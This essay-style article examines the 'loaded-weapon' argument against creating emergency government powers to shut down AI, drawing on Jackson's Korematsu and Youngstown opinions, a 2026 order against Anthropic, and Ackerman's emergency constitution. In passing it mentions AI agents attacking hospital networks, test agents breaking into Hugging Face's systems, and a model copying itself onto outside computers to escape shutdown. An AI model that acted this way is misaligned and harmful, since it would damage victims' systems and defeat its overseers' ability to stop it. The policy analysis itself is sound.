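# The loaded-weapon argument against building emergency powers over AI in advance

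## Jackson's warnings and what emergency control of AI would involve

The loaded-weapon argument is an objection to giving governments emergency powers over artificial intelligence (AI) before an emergency occurs. The objection is that once a power to halt AI systems exists, it is available to everyone who later holds it, including people its creators would never have trusted. Supporters of the opposing prepared-capacity argument reply that a government with no limited powers ready will improvise broader ones in a crisis. Supporters of a third position, the extra-legal view, think officials in a true emergency should act outside the law, admit it, and submit to judgment afterwards. All three positions concern emergency AI control capacity, which is the legal authority, technical means and trained institutions a government would need to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems quickly.

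The phrase "loaded weapon" comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson was writing about courts and armies, so how far his dissent supports an argument about AI depends on what he objected to.

### The Korematsu case

The United States declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941. On February 19, 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9066, which let the Secretary of War and certain commanders mark out military areas and exclude people from them. Congress did not add criminal penalties until a month later. General John DeWitt, the army's commander in the western states, used the order first to impose a night curfew on people of Japanese ancestry and then to exclude them. In March he forbade them to leave the area, and in May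 his Exclusion Order No. 34 required them to be out of it by noon on May 9. They could comply only by reporting to an "assembly center", from which the army could send them to camps for an indefinite time.

A federal court convicted Fred Korematsu, an American citizen whose loyalty nobody questioned, for staying in San Leandro, California, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that any law restricting a single racial group is suspect and that judges must give it "the most rigid scrutiny", but he gave the exclusion order very little. The army believed that the population contained an unknown number of disloyal people whom it could not quickly identify, and Black held that the Court could not reject this judgment as unfounded. He also confined the ruling to the exclusion order and declined to consider the detention that followed from it.

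Justice Frank Murphy, another of the three dissenters, tested the claim of urgency against the dates. The first exclusion order came nearly four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the army removed the last person almost eleven months after the attack. Murphy also pointed out that British hearing boards had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months and interned only 2,000.

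### Jackson's dissent

Jackson thought Korematsu's conviction was indefensible on its face, because guilt in American law is personal. A German enemy alien, or a paroled traitor with American-born ancestors, could have stood beside Korematsu without violating the order. But most of the dissent is about what courts should do with military orders in general.

Jackson conceded that a commander defending a threatened area has to succeed, and that nobody should expect each of his commands to pass the usual constitutional tests. But he argued that a commander's orders are not law, and that judges cannot tell whether they are necessary. No court had taken evidence on necessity in Korematsu's case, so the majority had only DeWitt's unsworn account, and in any future war the army will again have secrets it cannot show to a court. Judges who review a military order will therefore have to take the commander's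 word for it.

Jackson thought the Court's acceptance of the order did more lasting harm than the order itself. A military order usually ends with the emergency, and a later commander may revoke it sooner. But when a court holds that the Constitution permits the order, the ruling establishes a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon, ready for the hand of any authority" that can plausibly claim an urgent need. Each later use fixes the principle more firmly in law and extends it to new purposes.

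Jackson had taken part in his own example of this stretching. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), he joined the Court in upholding DeWitt's curfew. The Chief Justice took care to state in the opinion, more than once, that it settled nothing beyond the curfew. By the end of the next year, the majority in *Korematsu* had relied on it to uphold exclusion. This example makes the warning about stretching the best-supported part of Jackson's dissent.

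Jackson concluded that a civil court should refuse to enforce an unconstitutional order even if it made military sense, and he would have freed Korematsu. But he did not think the courts should have tried to stop the army. He believed the main restraint on those who command force had to come from the political judgment of their contemporaries and the moral judgment of history.

Jackson's colleagues and later readers found this hard to accept, and *A Commander's Power, A Civilian's Reason* (Barrett, 2005) collects their criticisms. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered in the case itself that an order is constitutional if it is a reasonable means of waging war, and that calling it reasonable but unlawful was a play on words. The law professor Eugene Rostow called the dissent an essay in nihilism. Charles Fairman, a scholar who had defended the exclusion, thought Jackson was telling officials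 that they might have to violate the Constitution to preserve the nation, which is close to the extra-legal view.

Barrett himself finds the position coherent and traces it to what Jackson had seen in government. In 1935 Jackson had been at Roosevelt's side while the President prepared to defy the Supreme Court if it ruled against him on the gold standard. A man with that memory had reason to doubt that a court order would stop a wartime president. Still, the critics have a point. On Jackson's reasoning a court frees the prisoner in front of it and leaves the army's programme running. (In *Ex parte Endo*, decided the same day, he did join a ruling that the government had no legal authority to detain a loyal citizen.)

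Jackson attacked approval after the fact. Nobody in *Korematsu* was proposing to create a power for a future crisis, and his dissent does not object to preparation. Applying it to AI therefore extends it from a judicial precedent to a statute or a piece of equipment. Part of the reasoning still applies, because a power created by statute can also outlast the need for it and pass to people the legislature did not foresee. Other parts fit less well, because a precedent has no expiry date and grows by analogy from case to case, whereas a legislature can write down a trigger (the fact or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power) and a sunset (a date on which the power ends unless the legislature renews it), or repeal the statute entirely. What happened to the Chief Justice's limits in *Hirabayashi* is a reason to doubt that written limits will hold, but it is one case, and it concerns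 a court's own words rather than a statute.

### The Youngstown concurrence

Eight years later, Jackson directly addressed emergency powers prepared in advance. In 1952 President Harry Truman, facing a strike during the Korean War, seized the country's steel mills without statutory authority, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In his concurrence, Jackson observed that the framers of the Constitution had provided for no emergency powers except the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention. He guessed that this was because they suspected such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

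Jackson took his evidence from Germany, which framed the Weimar Constitution after the First World War to secure its people's liberties. The constitution allowed the president to suspend individual rights temporarily when public safety was in serious danger. Governments of every political persuasion found this power tempting and used it more than 250 times in 13 years. Then Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all such rights, and they were never restored. For an opponent of advance powers over AI, this is a closer precedent than *Korematsu*, because the Germans wrote the power into their constitution before the crises in which they used it.

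But Jackson drew a different lesson from France and Britain. In France, only parliament could declare a "state of siege", and parliament could end it. Britain fought both world wars under what he called a temporary dictatorship, yet its ministers held their powers from a Parliament that could dismiss them. He concluded that a free country can live with emergency powers only if the executive who uses them does not also control them.

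Jackson even commended the American practice of preparing such powers by statute. Congress had passed laws that a president could use only in war or after proclaiming a national emergency, and in 1939 the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine of them. The public could learn the extent of the powers from these statutes, and the people affected could learn their rights and duties. An unwritten presidential power provided no such information, and Jackson saw no limit to it.

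Both sides can therefore cite the same opinion. Opponents of building emergency powers over AI in advance can point to its remark about kindling emergencies and to the German record, while supporters can point to the ninety-nine statutes. But supporters must also accept Jackson's condition that emergency powers be controlled from outside the executive. He was not confident that formal rules alone would ensure this. Party loyalty, he noted, extends a president's influence into the branches that should check him, and only Congress can prevent the loss of its own power.

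In *The Constitution in Crisis*, Segall (2025) takes from Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* that courts should distrust emergency powers unless Congress has clearly authorised them or disaster is unavoidable. He takes from Jackson's opinion in *Korematsu* that judges who cannot restrain a president must at least not ratify what he does. A clearly written statute for AI emergencies could meet the requirement of clear authorisation, but later presidents would inherit the powers it granted.

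### What became of Korematsu

Jackson expected the precedent to last long after the order had faded. DeWitt's programme did end, but Congress did not repeal the statute behind the conviction until 1976. In the same year, a proclamation declared that all authority under Executive Order 9066 had ended at the end of 1946. The government had gone thirty years without formally declaring the order over.

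District Judge Marilyn Patel vacated Korematsu's conviction on November 10, 1983, after researchers found documents showing that the government had withheld evidence from the courts (Sacramento State). *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction* (Patel, 1984) sets out successive drafts of a footnote to the government's Supreme Court brief. In the first draft, Justice Department lawyers disclosed that DeWitt's account of illegal radio transmitters and signals to ships conflicted with information the department held. The version that reached the Court omitted this admission. This supports Jackson's doubt that judges can assess military necessity, but for a worse reason than he gave, because officials withheld evidence they could have disclosed. Patel could correct only errors of fact, so the Supreme Court's ruling on the law remained.

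The Court disowned that ruling in 2018 in *Trump v. Hawaii*, a case about President Donald Trump's restrictions on entry to the United States by nationals of eight countries. The challengers argued that his purpose was to exclude Muslims. Roberts (2018), writing for a majority of five to four, upheld the restrictions. In a passage reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *Did the Supreme Court just overrule the Korematsu decision*, the Chief Justice also declared *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and quoted Jackson in rejecting it. He had just denied that *Korematsu* had any bearing on the case, so the statement is dicta, a remark that the decision did not need and that does not bind lower courts. Segall, who also calls it dicta, thinks it practically meaningless. The Yale Law Journal essay *Is Korematsu Good Law?* calls it empty too, though not mainly because it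 is dicta, and argues that it serves to hide how much the two decisions have in common.

Neal Katyal makes the same charge in his essay *Trump v. Hawaii*, which contends that the Court overruled *Korematsu* in name but kept its method. Katyal is not a neutral witness, since he argued the case for Hawaii and lost. But he also knew *Korematsu* from the government's side. In 2011, as Acting Solicitor General, he had formally confessed the Justice Department's error in that case. The majority in *Trump v. Hawaii* accepted the findings of a government review that it never saw, much as Black had accepted DeWitt's findings in *Korematsu*. Roberts had already rejected the comparison, arguing that forcing citizens into camps by race is nothing like a facially neutral rule on admitting foreigners. Katyal grants that the facts differ and bases his comparison on the Court's reasoning.

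He argues persuasively that deference survived, but it is harder to show that *Korematsu* was the weapon, because the majority drew much of its deference from an immigration statute. That statute is more useful for the argument about AI, since Congress had enacted it beforehand and a later president used it. It lets a president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" whenever he finds their entry detrimental to the national interest, for as long as he thinks necessary. Roberts remarked that the text "exudes deference to the President in every clause", and that none of the 43 earlier suspension orders had specified a precise end date. Congress had drafted the statute with hardly any of the features of a bounded power, meaning one limited in advance by trigger, scope, duration and outside review, so a supporter of prepared capacity can fairly answer that nobody on that side is asking for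 a grant of this kind.

### The parts of emergency AI control capacity

Jackson's warnings were about law, specifically a precedent, a constitutional clause and a statute. A government would need more than law to halt an AI system quickly.

Emergency control of AI would require legal authority to order a company to act on an AI system. For example, a statute could let a named official order a developer to suspend public access to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for 72 hours.

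Someone would then need stop capability, which is the technical means to carry out such an order, no matter who gives it. A developer has this capability if, for example, its engineers can shut down every copy of a model running in its data centres and have already tested the procedure.

Finally, emergency control requires people with the training and standing arrangements to decide and act. A government office might keep engineers on call who can read a developer's incident report, judge whether it justifies an order, and reach the person at the company who can carry it out.

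Any of these can exist without the others. An official with a valid order may find that the company cannot locate all the running copies of its model, and a company may be able to shut its model down in minutes even though no law lets anyone require it to.

The loaded-weapon argument applies differently to legal authority, stop capability and institutions. Legal authority is closest to what Jackson discussed, and a legislature can repeal it or let it expire. Stop capability is closest to an actual weapon, because the equipment works just as well for a holder who ignores the statute, and after a sunset date has passed. The worry about institutions is habit, which Jackson had in mind when he wrote of repetition embedding a principle in "our law and thinking". Someone can therefore oppose new legal authority and still consistently want every developer to have a tested way to shut down its own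 models.

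## The case against building the powers in advance

Jackson gave a warning and some examples. To apply the warning to AI, its supporters have to explain how a power that a legislature creates for a good reason later does harm. This could happen in at least five ways. The power may outlast its reason (persistence) or pass to a successor nobody foresaw (inheritance). Officials may use it for lesser needs because it is ready (ease of use) or against new targets (drift of purpose). It may also make an abuse look lawful and so harder to resist (legitimation). Each depends on a different premise, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

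### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Many of the critics who made this case in 2026 were reacting to a letter that the U.S. Commerce Department sent on June 12 to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

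The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

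Anthropic and the government were already in court. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation no American company had received before.

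The critics treat the June order as a preview of what a government does once it knows it can switch off a model. Supporters of prepared capacity can also cite the order, because it was an improvised power, meaning one that officials assemble during a crisis from hasty new law or from laws made for other purposes. The order relied on export law, which Congress did not write to halt AI models.

### Persistence and inheritance

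Someone has to act to end a power, and the people best placed to do so are often those who hold it. Suppose that after a serious incident Congress let an official suspend any frontier model for 72 hours. The developers might fix the flaw within a month, but the statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it or it expired. Controls built into equipment could last even longer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from a Washington think tank for chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". The control would remain in those chips for as long as they were in use.

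The problem of emergency powers outlasting their purpose may be worse for AI, because the technology changes so fast that the reason for a power can lapse early. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) warns that a permanent system for vetting models would "calcify around yesterday's threat models".

Within hours of taking office in 2025, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's executive order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) notes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that sixteen months later the same administration was reportedly considering government review of models before release. So a president may discard a predecessor's power and then want one like it. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes Congress, so the quick end of Biden's order is weak evidence of how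 long a shutdown statute would last.

The inheritance argument assumes only that whoever creates a power cannot choose everyone who will later hold it. Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, makes the strongest version of the argument, claiming that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power for the administration that inherits it". He does not show that this is inevitable, but the argument holds even if it is only a risk. The longer a power lasts, the more administrations will hold it, and the greater the chance that one will be willing to abuse it. If each new administration had a one in ten chance of being willing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the next five would be is about 41 percent.

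The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to limit or disable an AI system. One of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, is a Democrat who would be giving this power to a Republican administration, so he is evidently not relying on a political ally to hold it. An opponent would say he is relying instead on the bill's limits and on every later secretary to observe them.

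Who inherits an emergency power matters more with AI because a few companies supply models to a great many users. If thousands of firms made comparable models, a hostile official would need thousands of orders to cut users off. In June a single letter cut off users in the United Kingdom without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out. The same article notes that nearly all AI systems run in third-party data centres, which gives whoever holds the power a small number of places to apply pressure.

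### Lower cost of use

Officials probably use a power more often when using it takes less time and carries less political risk. A cabinet secretary could sign an order under a ready-made power over AI, whereas without one a president has to persuade Congress, or stretch an old statute and risk losing in court. If the power is available only after someone declares an emergency, officials also have a reason to declare one. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that leaders who want to rule by decree may be unable to resist exploiting or inventing crises. Her American example is Trump's declaration of a national emergency in 2019 to fund a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. An official who could not get a law passed against an embarrassing AI model might likewise declare the model an emergency.

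The June order was easy to issue. Rozenshtein explains that Commerce most likely used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual notice and public comment. R Street Institute asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability that surfaces, no matter who reports it. All software has vulnerabilities, so if any vulnerability were enough to justify an order, the government could always issue one. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, is said to have made the report about Fable. In an industry with so few companies, a later complaint could come from a rival with something to gain.

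Wide dependence on the same models means that a long shutdown harms the government too. Rozenshtein thinks officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. But dependence also makes the threat of a shutdown more frightening to the company, and a threat is easy to make. A developer that expects an order may give way before anyone issues it, which leaves a court with nothing to review. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) says that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported White House request, although OpenAI may simply have agreed with the reasons.

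### Drift of purpose

The trigger for an emergency power has to be fairly broad, because the people who write it do not know what the emergency will look like. A phrase such as "unacceptable risk" could cover a model that attacks power grids, and a later official could decide that it also covers a model that gives voters unwelcome answers. Loesel imagines a government that first makes approval depend on safeguards against cyberweapons and later asks a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

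Loesel's real example is China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services. The requirement was light at first, by Loesel's account, but regulators came to withhold approval until a model also satisfied them on "core socialist values". The example shows how a safety procedure can become a way to control speech, but it is weaker evidence of how likely this is in a country where a company can sue the government and win.

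Anthropic won, at least at first. The Pentagon had used a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, as TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026), Noble and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, say the court's preliminary injunction kept the sanctions from taking effect. They see the June order as more of the same, since the government left alone other models with similar abilities. They object to selective punishment, but would accept rules that respond to real risks and burden companies no more than necessary.

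The February dispute also shows that drift can work against safety, since the government was pressing the company to drop restrictions on how its models could be used. *From Oversight to Coercion*, a philosopher's article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that authoritarian governments often control technology by discrediting protective rules and making them burdensome to keep, rather than through direct censorship. On this view, officials could use a power created in the name of AI safety to punish a developer for its safeguards.

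Outsiders can detect drift only if they can see the grounds for an order. With AI, the government may have a good reason to hide those grounds, because a full description of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the government justified the June order on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. Even a voluntary review could lack transparency. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) quotes the law-and-economics scholar Kristian Stout, who fears that a process built on classified benchmarks could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

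### Legitimation

Companies obey and judges defer more readily when an official can point to a statute. In *Youngstown*, Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and at its "lowest ebb" when the action conflicts with the will of Congress. Frazier relies on that passage to argue that the president has no legal basis for mandatory vetting of AI models and that Congress must therefore pass a law. An opponent of advance powers can use the same passage to argue against passing one, because the law would move a later, worse president from the weakest legal position to the strongest.

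The two actions against Anthropic fit this pattern. Rozenshtein calls the supply chain designation legally dubious but finds the legal framework for the export order at least plausible on its face. Anthropic fought the designation in court, but it obeyed the export order the same night and then negotiated privately with the White House. The comparison proves little, because a company has many reasons to respond differently to the loss of government contracts and to an urgent security order. Still, Anthropic had a legal argument against even the export order. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' remote use of American software, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend them that far. A statute written to authorise shutdowns would remove that argument.

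### How far the critics go

Among these critics, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closest to opposing any federal power to shut down AI. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says that a mandated kill switch over an information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and that the bill is far more likely to be misused than to stop a cyberattack. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears about speech. R Street's objection is also part of a broader preference for markets, which readers need not hold to share the fear of abuse. Its *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* rejects government ownership of AI firms and even equity stakes in them.

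Others share the fear but reach a different conclusion. Londoño expects a vetting agency to punish companies that politicians dislike, yet he considers the White House's informal process in some ways worse than formal licensing, because nobody can trace or appeal its decisions. He wants Congress to pass a statute confined to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. His later article, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (October 2026), still argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Frazier wants sunsets and mandatory reviews in any vetting law, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. All three accept much of the case about abuse but prefer a bounded power to the present situation. To reach the loaded-weapon conclusion, they would also have to believe that even a well-drafted statute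 would make things worse.

### Objections that do not depend on abuse

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act often mix the fear of abuse with objections that would apply even if every future official were honest.

Some doubt that a shutdown switch would work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. But even a switch that failed in an emergency could be abused against a disfavoured company. A system that has copied itself onto machines outside its developer's control might survive a shutdown order, while a law-abiding company would comply with the same order that day.

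Another worry is security. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article acknowledges that the Clipper Chip endangered the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. A larger difference is that the chip gave the government direct access, while the bill would have developers operate their own controls when ordered to. Anthropic needed no new back door to turn off its models in June. The comparison fits licensed chips better, because an outsider could stop that hardware.

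Thierer also warns that companies might meet only the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety, and that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Reason cites commercial drones as a precedent, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for America's loss of that market to China.

Better engineering might resolve the doubts about the switch's reliability and security, and a lighter law might reduce the burden on innovation, but neither would reduce the risk of abuse. A switch that always worked, was secure from hackers and cost developers nothing would be even more useful to an official who wanted to misuse it.

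### Whether good limits would answer the argument

The simplest reply to the fear of abuse is to limit the powers well, for example with a narrow trigger, a short duration and court review. Holders of the loaded-weapon view would answer that people have to enforce those limits, and those people change too. A statute might require a technical agency to find a model dangerous before anyone could suspend it. A later president could replace the agency's head and let its experts leave without changing the statute's text. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) already blames the gutting of agencies and influence of outside interests for weakening trust in the government's ability to oversee AI.

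Goitein, who also works at the Brennan Center, gives this answer some historical support. Congress passed the main emergency statute in 1976, and she finds surprisingly little abuse of its powers before 2019. The statute left presidents broad discretion, so abuse was rare largely because they restrained themselves. After Trump abandoned that restraint, Biden tried to use emergency powers in a similar way in 2022 to forgive student debt. But the failure of weak limits does not show that strong ones would fail, and Goitein still thinks emergency powers have a place because Congress cannot always act fast enough.

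Officials can also bypass a limit. Ten days before the June order, the White House issued an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of frontier models. The administration then turned to export law, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". This suggests that neither passing a carefully limited AI statute nor refusing to pass one would confine a determined president.

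One difficulty for the loaded-weapon argument is that it seems to require officials who ignore the limits in a statute but respect the absence of one. Goitein describes a president who has claimed emergency powers that no law contains, and declining to create a power does little to restrain him. Supporters of the argument can reply that judges are better at stopping officials from using a power no law grants than from misusing one that a law does grant. In the student debt case, the Supreme Court could decide from the wording of the law that it allowed only smaller changes to loan terms. A judge deciding whether a model was truly dangerous would need evidence that the government might keep secret, and on that kind of question the majority in *Korematsu* deferred to the government. The reply is weaker against a limit such as a 72-hour maximum, because a judge needs no secret evidence to see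 that the time has run out.

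## The case for building limited powers in advance

Supporters of building limited powers in advance base their case on what officials are likely to do in a crisis if no law already sets limits. A court can hold officials to a 72-hour maximum, for example, only if a legislature has enacted one.

### From crisis to precedent

Suppose AI agents attack hospital networks in several states, and nobody yet knows which company's model they run on. The public demands action, but the government has no law suited to the attack, so officials search the laws they already have. They have reasons to pick the broadest. A vaguely worded statute is more likely to cover an event its drafters did not foresee. Officials also do not know how much power they will need, and voters will probably blame them more for a second attack than for an excessive order.

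A law that Congress wrote for trade or sanctions is unlikely to specify how strong the evidence against a model must be, which milder steps officials should try first, or when a developer may switch the model back on. Officials then have to settle these questions during the crisis, while deciding what to do about a particular company. The next administration can cite what they did, and if a court has upheld it, opponents will find it harder to challenge. Jackson described this effect of court approval in *Korematsu*. Supporters of preparing powers in advance can therefore use his warning in their own case, because they argue that improvising creates the loaded weapon.

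Preparation could interrupt this sequence because a legislature would decide what triggers the powers, what they cover, how long they last and how they are reviewed before anyone knew whom those rules would favour. During a crisis, legislators know which company is under suspicion and which party controls the executive. Years earlier they know neither, so members of both parties have reason to want limits that would protect them in opposition. With AI, legislators would be only partly ignorant, because few companies make frontier models and a Congress legislating in 2026 would know which of them the president had quarrelled with.

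Governments without prepared powers do not always take broad ones in a crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, before it knew where the attack came from. Supporters of preparing limited powers need only claim that some crises will be too large for companies to contain, and that officials without prepared powers will overreach in those.

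### Ackerman's emergency constitution

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) is the fullest general statement of the case for building limited powers in advance. Ackerman, a Yale law professor, wrote it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He feared a ratchet in which politicians would respond to each attack by passing repressive laws and promising greater security, then a different group would strike a few years later and the public would demand even harsher laws. He thought four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 would be enough to devastate civil liberties by 2050. He respected people who would defend every right in every crisis, but expected politicians to gain public approval by dismissing them.

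He therefore proposed letting the government detain suspects for 45 to 60 days without the usual evidence, a power he admitted would injure innocent people. In return, the government would have to win larger and larger majorities in the legislature to keep the emergency going.

| Stage of the emergency | Who must approve it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The executive alone | One week, or two at most if the legislature is not sitting |
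| First extension | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second extension | 60 percent | Two months |
| Third extension | 70 percent | Two months |
| Each later extension | 80 percent | Two months |

In the last stage, 21 senators out of 100 can end the emergency. Ackerman also expected a president who would soon need the opposition's votes to use the powers more mildly. He cared more about the rising majorities than the exact numbers, and in a shorter version for The American Prospect he wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details". South Africa's constitution already contained a simpler form of the idea, requiring a 60 percent majority for later renewals.

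Poland's constitution is stricter, and Ackerman thought it too strict. It allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single 60-day extension, after which the emergency legally ends even if the crisis continues. He called such a gap between law and reality an invitation to lawlessness. A 72-hour limit on AI shutdowns carries the same danger. If a model were still attacking hospitals on the fourth day and the law allowed no extension, officials would use a broader law or act without legal authority.

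Ackerman thought definitions could restrain a president only if the president also had to keep returning to other people for consent, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch a definition. So that this consent would be informed, he would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all the executive's documents. In an AI emergency, the president's political opponents would see even the evidence that the government had to keep from the public. Ackerman would have judges largely stay out of the initial decision to declare an emergency, but enforce the voting rules. A judge can easily tell that an emergency has ended if an extension needs 80 votes in the Senate and gets 75.

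He also wanted the government to compensate innocent detainees out of the security agencies' own budgets, so that an agency would lose money by holding people it had no reason to hold. An AI statute could copy this by making an agency pay the developer for a suspension that proved groundless. But an agency worried about its budget might then hesitate to order a justified suspension.

Ackerman's trigger is harder to copy, because he would allow an emergency only after an actual attack. He rejected a "clear and present danger" test because security services always report serious threats and mark the reports top secret, so a president could nearly always claim that the test was met. That reasoning applies well to the June order against Anthropic, whose grounds outsiders could not check. But a government may need to stop an AI system before it does any damage. If a developer found that its model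 had begun copying itself onto outside computers, a law that required a completed attack would not yet allow the government to use its emergency powers.

Ackerman's legal defence of the rising majorities would not carry over easily either. He accepted that Congress should not generally require later Congresses to reach a supermajority before acting under a law. He made an exception for his own proposal because it suspended habeas corpus, which the Constitution permits only in cases of rebellion or invasion. A law for shutting down AI models would not suspend habeas corpus. Congress could still give it an ordinary sunset, which Ackerman considered constitutionally sound. He also conceded that a later Congress could repeal his whole framework by a simple majority, though he hoped the public fight over repeal would deter it.

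He acknowledged the loaded-weapon argument, which he summarized as "If you build it, they will come". Officials with emergency powers might use them for moderate crises that ordinary law could handle. But he replied that relying on the courts instead works only when emergencies are rare. American courts had tended to permit abuses during a crisis and repudiate them over the following decades, as happened after *Korematsu*. If attacks came every few years, the courts would have no time to recover. He admitted, though, that no legal structure would save civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. His case therefore applies to emergencies that recur but remain exceptional. If dangerous AI incidents became routine, a government would need permanent regulation rather than an emergency law.

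### The replies to Ackerman

In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004), a law professor at Georgetown, agreed that it was right to plan before the next attack and thought the rising majorities might end emergencies on time. But a time limit does not settle which powers a government should have while the emergency lasts. After September 11 the government detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its antiterrorism campaign, and by early 2004 it had found none of them to be involved with al Qaeda or the attacks. It had charged three with a terrorism-related crime, and two of them were acquitted of the terrorism charges. Cole found the same failure in the mass arrests of 1919 and the internment of Japanese Americans. He concluded that detention without suspicion did not make anyone safer, and that locking up harmless people to reassure the public was wrong however short the detention.

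Switching off a model is much less serious than imprisoning a person, so Cole's moral objection has less force against a shutdown power, but his demand that each power be justified separately still applies in full. A 72-hour limit makes a shutdown order less dangerous, but it is no reason to think the order would stop an attack.

Cole also noticed that most detentions would come in the first weeks after an attack, before the rising majorities had any effect. Emergencies involving AI may be even shorter. Anthropic restored its models worldwide 19 days after the order, on July 1. Under Ackerman's timetable, the executive could have kept them off for the first week by itself, and for the remaining days with one simple-majority vote. The limits that matter most for AI are therefore those that apply on the first day, such as a rule about what evidence an official must have before signing an order.

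Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were more sceptical. They called Ackerman's essay brave, and the most ambitious of many attempts to close what they named the "Jackson gap". Jackson wanted to keep necessity from distorting the Constitution without exposing the country to the dangers of following it strictly, but he never found a scheme that would do both. Tribe and Gudridge doubted that elaborate new doctrine could do so either.

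A power to stop AI may not need to be an emergency power. Perez points out that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893, and that courts and agencies have long ordered and reviewed stops such as the grounding of aircraft. A legislature could treat a dangerous model the same way, under ordinary administrative law with ordinary appeals. Officials would then have no need to declare an emergency, and so no reason to invent one, but they might find it easier to use the power often.

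### What the AI proposals would build

Most proposals for AI preparedness emphasize shutdown orders less than the word "weapon" suggests. In an early proposal from 2024, Akash Wasil and co-authors assessed how well the U.S. government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. They considered three scenarios in which the danger comes from outside the government: a system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

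*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mainly recommends building institutions. It calls for a well-funded federal centre of technical expertise, protection for whistleblowers, joint exercises with companies, and a review after each incident. Officials would also plan for likely scenarios so that they could change policy quickly, and one of these plans would introduce compulsory testing if voluntary arrangements failed. None of the report's nine recommendations would create a standing power to shut down a model.

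The report is mainly concerned with a government that acts out of fear. It argues that a serious incident could set American AI back for years, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did nuclear energy, and that practised officials would be less likely to respond with blunt regulation. This is the same causal chain, with lost innovation as the final harm. The recommendations would do less to stop a calm official who wants to punish a company, and who could even use a centre that holds information on every developer's weaknesses.

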